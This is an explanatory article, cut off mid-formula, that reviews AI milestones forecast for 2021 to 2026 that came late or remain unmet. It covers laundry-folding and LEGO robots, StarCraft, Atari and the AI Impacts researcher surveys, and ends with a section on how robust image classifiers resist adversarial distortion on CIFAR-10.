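# AI milestones that arrived later than forecast or remain unmet, 2021 to 2026

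## What counts as a late or unmet milestone

An AI milestone is a stated achievement that people can judge as met or unmet by a given date, such as winning a gold medal in a mathematics contest or driving a taxi with nobody at the wheel. Researchers, forecasters and company executives have predicted dates for such achievements for decades. Between 2024 and 2026, AI reached many milestones earlier than predicted, especially on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Other milestones missed their predicted dates over the same years. Robotaxis and household robots are the familiar examples, and others include image classifiers that resist deliberate distortion and agents (AI systems that take a series of actions with tools such as a browser) that can work for long stretches without supervision.

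A milestone can be called late only if someone gave a date for it beforehand and there is a rule for deciding what counts as meeting it.

### Medians, platforms and promises

A group's median forecast is the middle answer when many people are asked the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of this kind with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. An expert whose median is 18% for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 thinks the true share is equally likely to be above or below 18%. The panel's forecast is the median of these individual medians. When the question asks for the year a milestone will be reached, the median is the year by which the group gives it a 50% chance of having happened, which is the milestone's *due date*.

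Median forecasts have a decent record compared with individual ones. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. But medians hide experts' individual uncertainty and their disagreement with one another, which Murphy and colleagues found each accounted for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that the wording of a survey question can shift experts' answers, those who reply may be unrepresentative, and a number they have just seen can pull their estimates toward it.

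People sometimes repeat a median forecast without the condition attached to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as a commercial system that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The panel's unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 40% (half of 80%) than 50%, and the year by which the panel's odds reach 50% is somewhat later.

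A forecasting platform's estimate differs mainly in that it keeps changing. Metaculus, the best-known platform for AI questions, lets anyone with an account enter and revise a forecast, and publishes a running community estimate. The number of forecasters varies widely by question. Only 15 people had answered Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* by March 2025, while more than 1,500 had answered its best-known question about general AI.

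A dated promise is a public statement by a company or person that something will happen by a named time, with no probability attached. Leaders of the companies building the most capable models have said that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel about three scenarios for 2030, and the average expert gave a 23% probability to the "rapid" scenario, the closest of the three to what those leaders describe.

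### What a miss is worth

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of several events a 50% chance of happening by 2025, about half of them should miss that date. With ten unrelated events, the expected number of misses is five, and the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 18.

A broken promise is stronger evidence of overconfidence than a missed median forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a promise expresses 95% confidence, and that the events an overconfident forecaster predicts arrive on time only 20% of the time. A promise then has a 5% chance of being broken if the confidence was deserved and an 80% chance if it was not, so a broken promise favors overconfidence by 16 to 1. For a missed median, the two chances are 50% and 80%, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. It would take six missed medians in a row, on unrelated events, to provide as much evidence as one broken promise.

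In practice the gap is probably smaller. AI milestones are usually related (clumsy robot hands would delay both laundry and dishwashing), so a run of missed medians is weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests. An executive who names a year may want to attract investors or hurry the engineers, and may never have been 95% confident. If so, the miss gives more reason to stop reading such statements as forecasts than to revise estimates of how hard the technology is.

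How far the date slips also matters, and a forecast with a range makes this easy to see. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) collects forecasts of when a single system will be able to pass several very different tests, including the video game Montezuma's Revenge. At the end of August 2025, the community median was April 19, 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from January 2026 to June 2030. Arrival in 2028 would be unremarkable on that forecast, which gave a one-in-four chance that no such system would arrive by June 2030.

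By late July 2026 the median had moved to August 23, 2028, according to Metaculus's own list of questions on general AI. As of October 2026 neither that date nor the August 2025 median has come, so the forecast can't yet be scored as a miss, even though the median moved sixteen months later in eleven months. Whether the expected wait grew or shrank depends on the starting month. In February 2025 the Metaculus median was October 21, 2027. It then moved earlier, and by the end of October 2025 the Metaculus page was back at October 17, 2027. The expected wait in late July 2026 was about 25 months, compared with about 32 in February 2025 and about 20 in August 2025.

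An older estimate on the same question missed. The Manifold prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* records that the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025 when the market opened. The Metaculus question was still unresolved after that date. One question can therefore have a missed date and several pending ones, so a fair comparison has to use the date each forecast gave when it was recorded.

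### One robot, four dates

The other half of the problem is what "happened" means. Take an invented robot whose job is to empty the dishwasher.

Suppose that in 2027 one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in under a year, build a robot that puts dishes away, but chooses not to. The task is then *feasible* in the sense used in the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, although no such robot exists. In 2029 a company films its robot putting plates away in a kitchen that its engineers have arranged, perhaps by taking the doors off the cupboards. The company may not mention how many attempts the film needed. This is a *demonstration*, because the robot has done the task at least once under conditions its makers chose. In 2034, 200,000 households rent one, and on most evenings it handles their chipped mugs and badly stacked bowls. This is *deployment at scale*. In 2038 statisticians find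 for the first time that people in those households spend fewer hours on housework, or that canteens employ fewer kitchen staff for the same number of meals. This is the first measured *economic effect*, eleven years after the task became feasible.

Suppose a forecaster in 2024 gave even odds to "a robot that can empty a dishwasher" by 2030. The same robot could be three years early judged by feasibility, one year early by the film, four years late by deployment, and eight years late by economic effect, because the forecaster didn't define the phrase precisely.

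Real cases do not always follow this order. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* treats worker displacement as a lagging indicator for many jobs, because regulation and friction slow adoption even where the technology is good enough, but it expects some employers to deploy AI systems before the technology is ready. Revenue can also exceed forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected very fast progress. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But revenue measures what customers pay, and an economic effect in the dishwasher sense would have to show up in what those customers get done.

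### The four verdicts

A milestone is *met late* when somebody reached it, in the sense the forecast intended, after the due date. It is *met in part* when somebody reached it only under a weaker reading of the forecast. For example, if the forecast was that a robot would empty a dishwasher on its own, the milestone is met in part when the robot does so with a remote worker steering its arms. A milestone is *unmet* when the due date has passed and nobody has reached it. It is *undecided* when there is too little public evidence to tell whether somebody reached it, as when a company publishes only a video. A milestone that is not yet due gets no verdict.

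Most of the arguments are about the line between full and partial success. Second Thoughts gives the first published book by a computer program as an example of a milestone that is too loose. A simple program called Racter met it in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of largely pleasant nonsense that probably found a publisher only because a computer had written it. The same essay warns about proxy tests, which stand in for a real task because they are easier to mark. GPT-4, for example, could pass the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that practicing law requires. One of the few sound milestones, according to the essay, is a robot that can do the laundry in a "random house", meaning a real home that neither the robot nor its developers have seen before.

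Murphy and colleagues write the rules for judging each question in advance and show them to the forecasters. Without such rules, people with opposite views can each claim afterwards to have been right. Even so, they had to drop a question about AI in schools because too many respondents had misread it. Forecasts made before this practice became common need some interpretation. Forecasts of what would be feasible need the most, because the absence of a product does not prove that nobody could have built one.

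### The milestones that came early

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast, among other questions, when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six very hard problems for secondary-school students. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups spent four months trying to persuade each other, with incentives to share their best arguments. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so both groups' due dates must have been later, presumably by years.

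Forecasters had largely caught up by the time it happened. In March 2025, the median forecast among 15 people on Metaculus was November 2025. Their question also set a harder condition, because it required a publicly available model and the models that won in July were experimental.

The significance of the medal is in some dispute. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the Google and OpenAI systems solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything a system had solved. That is a fair objection to treating the medal as a leap in ability, but it doesn't change the date of the milestone, because the 2022 question was about gold. The objection was also much weaker a year later, when several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad,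 according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult problems that the research organization Epoch AI maintains. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-5 Pro then reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds up to 98%.

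The first and last of those numbers are not strictly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems across the whole benchmark and removed twelve, and scores rose across the board (Digital Applied, 2026). The corrections explain some of the rise, but not the increase from 5% to 38%, which happened before them. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4. This is less worrying because its model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved only 25% of those problems, compared with 55% of the ones Epoch had kept back.

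In 2025 the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel expected AI to score 75% on the easier Tiers 1 to 3 by 2030. By June 2026 the two leading models scored about 87% on the corrected problems, according to Digital Applied, a vendor's blog that took the figure from a secondary leaderboard. Even allowing for the weak source and the corrections to the test, AI passed the forecast score more than three years early.

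AI scores on benchmarks do not always exceed forecasts, and a shorter forecast leaves less room for surprise. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, conducted about a year ahead, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming repairs. Participants in the 2022 tournament, though cautious on some other questions, overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, while the Forecasting Research Institute puts the actual amount at 0.01 million.

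The cases below, including robust image classifiers, robotaxis and household robots, were chosen because they were late, so they cannot show how often AI forecasts miss. Estimating that would require a list of milestones fixed in advance, counting both hits and misses. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed one such list, the 32 milestones in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, and judged the median dates "just right" overall.

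## Tasks that AI researchers expected by the mid-2020s

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times, and the 2016 list that Asterisk reviewed comes from the first survey. That survey is the most useful for judging which milestones are late, because most of its forecast dates have passed and the exact wording of each task is on record.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied, giving forecasts for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each person saw only a few tasks, chosen at random, so some forecasts rest on very few answers: 24 for the video game StarCraft, 30 for laundry and 31 for telephone banking.

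Most respondents were academics who worked on machine learning, and someone who trains image classifiers may know little about robot hands. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their sample didn't represent AI as a whole. They pointed to another survey in which roboticists gave similar dates for human-level AI, but said the groups might disagree on other questions.

### From answers to due dates

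Survey respondents estimated when each task would become feasible for one of the best-resourced laboratories, whether or not it chose to do it. Some got a fixed-probabilities form and gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Others got a fixed-years form and gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but people answer them differently. In 2016 the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities form gave AI an even chance of composing a top-40 song within ten years, while the median respondent to the fixed-years form gave it only a 27.5% chance. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form produces better forecasts, so they gave the two equal weight.

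The researchers turned each person's three answers into a complete forecast by fitting a gamma curve, a standard shape for waiting times. The curve starts at zero probability at the time of the survey and climbs toward 100%, and two parameters control how soon and how sharply it climbs. If F(t) is the probability that the task is feasible within t years, and p is the probability given for year t, the fit minimizes the sum of (F(t) − p)² over the person's three points. The researchers then averaged all the curves year by year. The "median" in their results is the year when this average curve reaches 50%.

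That can differ from the middle respondent's answer. For example, three invented respondents might give even-odds dates 2, 4 and 40 years away. If each is given the simplest gamma curve, which has a constant chance of success per year, the middle answer is 4 years, but the average curve reaches 50% only after about 5.1 years, because the third person's curve has contributed almost nothing by then. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that, for the broader question of when machines could do all human work, taking medians instead of averages changed the combined forecast greatly, while more flexible curves made almost no difference.

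For the six late tasks discussed below, the median answer to the fixed-probabilities form alone differs from the combined date by about a month (laundry) to just over two years (telephone banking). A one-year delay may therefore result only from how the researchers combined the answers, though a delay of four years or more is harder to explain that way.

### The later rounds

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the second and third rounds of the survey, which had 738 respondents in summer 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. Both rounds kept all the old tasks, including any that AI might already have done. Forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks were later than in 2016, and three were earlier.

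Some of the shift to later dates between 2016 and 2022 was automatic and doesn't show that researchers had been too optimistic. The 2016 forecast for Angry Birds was 2019, and a gamma curve fitted in 2022 can't put even odds on a year that is already over. Respondents who thought AI had mastered a task long ago also had no natural way to say so, because they were asked how many more years it would take. The shift is better evidence of earlier over-optimism for tasks whose original dates were still well ahead in 2022.

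Over the same years, researchers pushed back their forecasts for many specific tasks but moved their forecasts for AI in general earlier. The surveys' most general milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers gave it an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the first round, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third.

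The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results were published only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 responses, and the year by which high-level machine intelligence was given a 50% chance of arriving had moved earlier again, to 2042. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds participants. Portfolio covers the questions about general AI and its risks but not those about individual tasks, so the task forecasts discussed here stop at the 2023 survey.

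### Six tasks past their due dates

The 2016 respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by mid-2026. The table shows the six with the strongest case for being late. Each due date is mid-2016 plus the respondents' median forecast in years.

| Task | Decisive condition | Median (years) | Due | Verdict, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Play new levels "better than the best human players" | 3 | Mid-2019 | Undecided |
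| Folding laundry | "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 5.6 | Early 2022 | Unmet |
| StarCraft 2 | Beat the best players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen" | 6 | Mid-2022 | Met in part |
| Half of Atari games | Beat novices "after only 20 minutes of training play time" | 6.6 | Early 2023 | Undecided |
| Telephone banking | Match human operators "without annoying customers more than humans" | 8.2 | Autumn 2024 | Undecided |
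| LEGO | Assemble any set from its instructions, with "non-specialized robotics hardware" | 8.4 | Late 2024 | Unmet |

**Laundry.** Before 2022, robots could fold three to six garments an hour. That year, engineers from Berkeley and Karlsruhe presented SpeedFolding, a two-armed research robot that could fold 30 to 40. It could pick up a crumpled garment, smooth it out and fold it in just under two minutes on average, and it succeeded 93% of the time. A shop employee can fold a T-shirt in well under a minute, so the robot still took at least twice as long as the milestone allowed.

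Robot companies have since filmed much smoother folding, but the films don't show whether a robot could keep pace with a median employee through a mixed pile of clothes that somebody else chose. That would take a timed comparison with shop staff, and no company appears to have published one that its robot won. This verdict is probably the most likely in the table to change soon, because so many companies are working on it. In October 2023, more than a year after the due date, the survey respondents still gave the task better than even odds of becoming feasible within ten years.

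**LEGO.** This milestone is difficult because the robot must be able to build *any* set. Grace and colleagues told the 2016 respondents that the state of the art was a robot joining single large pieces. Research robots have since built small structures from standard bricks. A commercial set can have thousands of pieces, some tiny or flexible, and the robot would have to interpret instructions given as drawings. The condition also excludes machines designed specifically to snap bricks together. Nobody has shown a general-purpose robot that comes close to this, so the milestone is unmet.

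**StarCraft.** In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players, winning all five games against each, and in 2019 it reached the game's top league, Grandmaster. If the milestone had been to beat professional players, AI would have met it more than three years early.

As worded, the milestone requires an AI to beat the best players. AlphaStar had too few results against them, and those results depended too much on special conditions, to show that it could. The milestone also specifies video of the screen as the input. AlphaStar instead received structured data from the game, such as lists of units and their properties, so it never had to recognize a half-hidden unit in a crowded picture.

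To meet the second condition, DeepMind could have trained a separate image-recognition system to turn the picture into the data that AlphaStar expected, which may not have been very hard for a company with its resources. AlphaStar also played under limits on how fast it could act, which the milestone does not mention, and it would have been stronger without them. These are reasons to think that the full task was feasible by 2022, but they do not prove it, so "met in part" seems the fairest description.

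**Atari.** The 20-minute limit makes this a test of how quickly a system can learn. The original program that learned Atari games from the screen needed hundreds of hours of play. By 2020 Agent57, also from DeepMind, had beaten the usual human reference scores on all 57 games in the standard set, but after an enormous amount of practice. In 2021 EfficientZero, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley, scored above the human reference on at least half of a set of 26 games after about two hours of play per game.

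The standard version of the test uses a two-hour limit, six times the 20 minutes the milestone allows, and researchers have had little reason to try the shorter time. However, the human scores came from a professional game tester who had practiced, while the milestone asks only for a win over novices. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so whether the milestone has been met remains undecided.

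**Angry Birds.** The combined forecast gave this task even odds by mid-2019, the earliest date on the list, though some measures ranked it second easiest. The player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and programs have long competed at the game in an annual contest held alongside IJCAI, a major AI conference. As of February 2023, no public result showed a program that could beat the best humans on new levels. The reason is probably not a deep obstacle, given what AI had done in Go and StarCraft by then, so the verdict depends on how one counts a task that the leading laboratories have ignored.

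**Telephone banking.** The survey's description includes "many one-off tasks", such as helping a customer to order a replacement card or understand part of the bank's website. Understanding such requests is no longer the obstacle it was in 2016, but whether the milestone as written has been met is undecided. Judging it would require measuring whether the system annoys customers more than human operators do on the same kinds of calls. If a bank sends simple calls to the system and difficult ones to people, the comparison will be biased in the system's favor. A bank may also refuse to let an AI system act on customers' accounts for legal or security reasons, even if the system would do it well, but such a refusal has no bearing on feasibility.

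### The race that isn't due yet

One robotics task on the list may be achieved earlier than forecast. The respondents' median estimate was 11.8 years, or spring 2028, for a two-legged robot that could beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers through city streets.

Beijing first held a half marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. The winner took about two hours and 40 minutes, slower than many amateur runners. In the April 2026 race, a robot from the phone maker Honor reportedly finished in about 50 minutes, faster than the men's world record of about 57. At that pace, the robot would run 5 kilometers in roughly 12 minutes, while the fastest men take nearly 13.

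If the time is right, a laboratory could very probably stage and win the 5-kilometer race now, about two years ahead of the forecast. A half marathon on a course prepared for robots is not quite the race that the survey describes, and the milestone isn't due, so it gets no verdict here. But the result already counts against any simple rule that robots are late and software is early. Running on a known road requires balance and powerful motors, and the robot doesn't have to handle anything. Laundry and LEGO are almost entirely about handling things. (Truck driving, which the survey treated as an occupation and dated to 2027, is different again and comes up with the robotaxis.)

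### Tasks from the same list that came early

The 2016 respondents expected AI to take 33.8 years, until spring 2050, to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In November 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

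The company reported that result itself, on questions that had been public for nearly a year, so alone it might deserve some suspicion. The perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad make it much easier to believe. Even if the Putnam milestone is dated from those scores, it was met more than 23 years early.

School essays and simple Python programs also came early, though by much less. The Python task was to write short, readable code for algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. Survey respondents expected this by autumn 2024, and OpenAI's Codex could do it in 2021. The survey says to suppose that the system is given *only* a specification and some examples. "Given" more naturally refers to what the system receives with the task than to everything it trained on, since the respondents would presumably not have required a human programmer to have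 never seen a sorting algorithm. On the broader reading, Codex doesn't count, because it had trained on a vast amount of public code that surely included quicksort.

The researchers' combined forecast was that by early 2026 AI would write an essay that could earn high grades in a high-school history class and get past plagiarism detectors. In the first weeks of 2023 it was still doubtful that AI could do this, and one history teacher gave two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. Better models followed within months, and the milestone was met about three years earlier than the combined forecast. However, the median answer to the fixed-probabilities form of the question alone was seven years, or mid-2023, which would make that forecast almost exactly right.

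No such adjustment makes the forecasts an accurate ranking of difficulty. Respondents expected the Putnam milestone to take six times as long as the laundry milestone, but AI has so far reached only the Putnam milestone.

### How the whole list looked in 2023

The 2016 researchers' forecasts were more accurate overall than the most striking cases suggest. In February 2023 one analyst reviewed all 32 tasks and judged that 10 had been achieved publicly, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' probabilities. The analyst compared the tasks achieved after six and a half years with those the researchers had expected to be feasible after five and a half, because "feasible" allows a laboratory up to a year to do the work.

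The analyst used only the answers to the fixed-probabilities form, so those forecasts do not match the dates in the table above. On those answers, eight tasks had at least even odds of being feasible by the cutoff. Four had happened:

- winning at poker
- sorting very long lists
- grouping images of unfamiliar objects
- answering easily searchable factual questions

The four tasks that had not been achieved were Angry Birds, laundry, StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari task. Eight events that each have at least a 50% chance should produce four or more successes on average, so four successes is unremarkable. It is odd, though, that three of the four failures are games and the other is a robotics task.

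The researchers had given the other 24 tasks less than even odds, but AI had achieved six of them: writing Python code, transcribing speech, generating video of a scene from a new angle, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of difficult factual question. The analyst concluded that AI had progressed faster in text and code than the researchers expected, and more slowly in games and robotics.

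The analyst also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 to 0.29. So in 2023 there was no sign that the researchers were too optimistic or too pessimistic on the whole. Randomly shuffling their forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31, which suggests that they knew something about which tasks would come first, despite their forecast for the Putnam competition.

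These figures are uncertain because whether a task has been achieved is often a matter of opinion. After readers objected, the analyst reversed two judgments, changing StarCraft to unmet and explaining moves to met. The analyst's 90% range for the number achieved was 7 to 15. The score also covers only the first few years, so it excludes the Putnam result and anything else from 2024 onward.

### Did anybody try?

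One defense of the missed forecasts is that some of these tasks remain unachieved because nobody with enough money cared about them. An AI company would have difficulty convincing its investors that its best engineers should work on Angry Birds, for example.

When judging whether a task was "feasible", respondents had to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do it, so a lack of interest can't by itself make their forecasts wrong. But this definition doesn't help anyone score the forecasts later, because how much a missing demonstration proves depends on how hard people tried.

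The lack of a demonstration is stronger evidence that a task was infeasible when more effort has gone into it. Suppose, for illustration, that folding laundry and winning at Angry Birds each had a 50% chance of being feasible by a certain date. If folding laundry was feasible, there was an 80% chance that somebody would have done it and shown the result, because many companies want to sell such a robot. For Angry Birds, that chance was only 10%. If neither has been shown, the probability that folding laundry was feasible should drop from 50% to about 17%, while the probability for Angry Birds should drop only to about 47%.

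The defense works for Angry Birds, and fairly well for the Atari task, where researchers settled on a different time limit. It works only partly for StarCraft, because DeepMind did try and got most of the way before stopping, though the missing piece, playing from video, was never the focus of its work. The analyst who scored the list roughly guessed that serious attempts starting in early 2022 would have had a 40% to 50% chance of achieving two out of Angry Birds, 20-minute Atari, laundry, and mastering Go with no more practice than a human champion gets, but put little weight on that number.

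It is less clear whether low demand explains the delay with LEGO. Hardly anyone needs a robot that builds LEGO sets, but manufacturers badly want robots that can pick up small parts and press them together accurately, and they have funded a lot of research on it. Low demand does not explain the delay with laundry, because people have wanted a machine to do it for decades and companies have spent years trying to build one.

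The defense also applies to the milestones that came early. If tasks become feasible before anyone demonstrates them, the dates given above for Python programs, school essays and the Putnam are the latest possible ones. Dating milestones by feasibility instead of demonstration would remove some of the games from the list of late milestones, but it would also make the successes in text, code and mathematics even earlier.

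## Image classifiers that resist deliberate distortion

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to judge than forecasts of what is feasible, because the outcome is a published number. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. After one year, scores on three of the benchmarks were higher than the forecasters had expected, but the score was lower than expected on the fourth, which measures how well image classifiers withstand deliberate distortion.

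### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make an AI system err. With images, the change is usually too small for a person to notice. In a well-known case from 2014, researchers at Google added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and a classifier labeled the result a gibbon with 99% confidence. The noise was calculated, though it looked random. An attacker who can inspect a classifier can calculate how each pixel affects its answer, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely. The effects of these tiny changes add up across thousands of pixels.

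Researchers usually study the problem on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. In the standard test, the attacker may change each value by up to 8, a limit written as 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has looked for the most damaging change within the limit. *Clean accuracy* is the share it labels correctly when the pictures are unaltered.

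A robust accuracy figure depends on the attack used to measure it, since a better attack might have fooled the classifier more often. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) scored 51% against a common attack and 42% against AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, and so do the figures below unless stated otherwise.

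### Adversarial training

The main defense is to attack the classifier while it is learning. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the idea as a contest in which the designer tries to minimize the error that an attacker is trying to maximize. In symbols, the designer looks for the network settings θ that minimize the average of

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than 8/255 per value,

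where x is a picture, y its correct label, f the classifier with settings θ, and L a measure of how wrong the answer is.

Nobody can calculate that maximum exactly, so the training program approximates it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that starts from a small random change to the picture and takes ten steps. At each step, the program moves every color value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the error, then trims any total change that exceeds 8/255. After the last step, it adjusts the network to label the altered picture correctly. Because of these steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

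Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy, because it teaches the network to ignore useful clues that an attacker could fake. In a hypothetical example, a faint fur texture identifies cats 95% of the time and ear shape 85%. An ordinary classifier will rely heavily on the texture. If an attacker can erase the texture or paint it onto a dog within the distortion limit, a robust classifier has to use ear shape instead, so it makes more mistakes even on unaltered images.

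*VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with an ordinary one. On clean pictures, the ordinary classifier scored 99.44% and the robust ones scored between 82% and 94%. The gap was still substantial when both kinds had the same network design. Clean accuracy also falls as the classifier is made to withstand larger attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a low-compute form of adversarial training gave a clean accuracy of 89% for an attack limit of 2/255, 80% for 8/255 and 71% for 12/255.

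### What the forecasters expected

Steinhardt ran the contest through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt's first review, compares the forecasts for June 30, 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Content | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
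|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something-Something v2 | Recognizing actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Robust CIFAR-10 | Labeling attacked pictures (limit 8/255) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, while those for the other two benchmarks fell inside. The intervals may have been too narrow, because Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions. The prizes were also small, at about $80 per participant for each benchmark across all four years. But Steinhardt had thought the MATH forecast too optimistic when it was made, and suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have guessed even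 lower.

Google's Minerva model raised the record on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, MATH would also have counted as behind schedule.

In 2021 the forecasters predicted MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The actual score in June 2023 was 69.6%, according to Steinhardt's second review, *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), so AI passed the 2025 forecast at least two years early. OpenAI's o1 model reached about 95% in September 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 97% on a 500-problem sample of the test.

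MMLU scores also exceeded the forecasts, even after forecasters had seen how wrong the first ones were. In July 2022, the median Hypermind forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt publicly called too low. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues ran also underestimated progress, at first giving only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%.

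The robustness miss looks minor by comparison, at under four points and well within the range forecasters thought possible. A single missed median is also weak evidence of overconfidence. However, forecasters had expected an improvement of about four points and got none. The record in June 2022 appears to have been one that DeepMind researchers set in March 2021, before the contest opened.

### Robust accuracy since 2022

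In February 2023 a classifier reached 70.69%, slightly above the forecast for June 2022 but about seven months late. The improvement came largely from better training data. The classifier learned from 50 million pictures made by an image generator, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. A modified network raised the record to 71.07% later that year.

In April 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached 73.71% accuracy on deliberately distorted images and 93.68% on undistorted ones. A few months later, a follow-up that modified their network reported about 75% on distorted images. The 75% figure may be too high, because changes added after training can make an attack less effective without making the classifier much more robust.

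Progress since then has been slow. *Auto-ART* (2026), an April paper on automated robustness testing, still describes the 70.69% classifier as state of the art. Other recent work aims to make smaller networks more robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of about five points for one small network against a set of attacks, again with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

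Between June 2022 and April 2024, the best classifier's error rate on deliberately distorted images fell from about 33% to 26%. By comparison, the best model's error rate on the MATH benchmark fell from about 50% to 5% between June 2022 and September 2024.

### How far more computing power would go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether robust classifiers were simply too small or had seen too few pictures. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures, varying the quality of the pictures as well. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's error from the resources used to train it. With perfect artificial pictures, one version is

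L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

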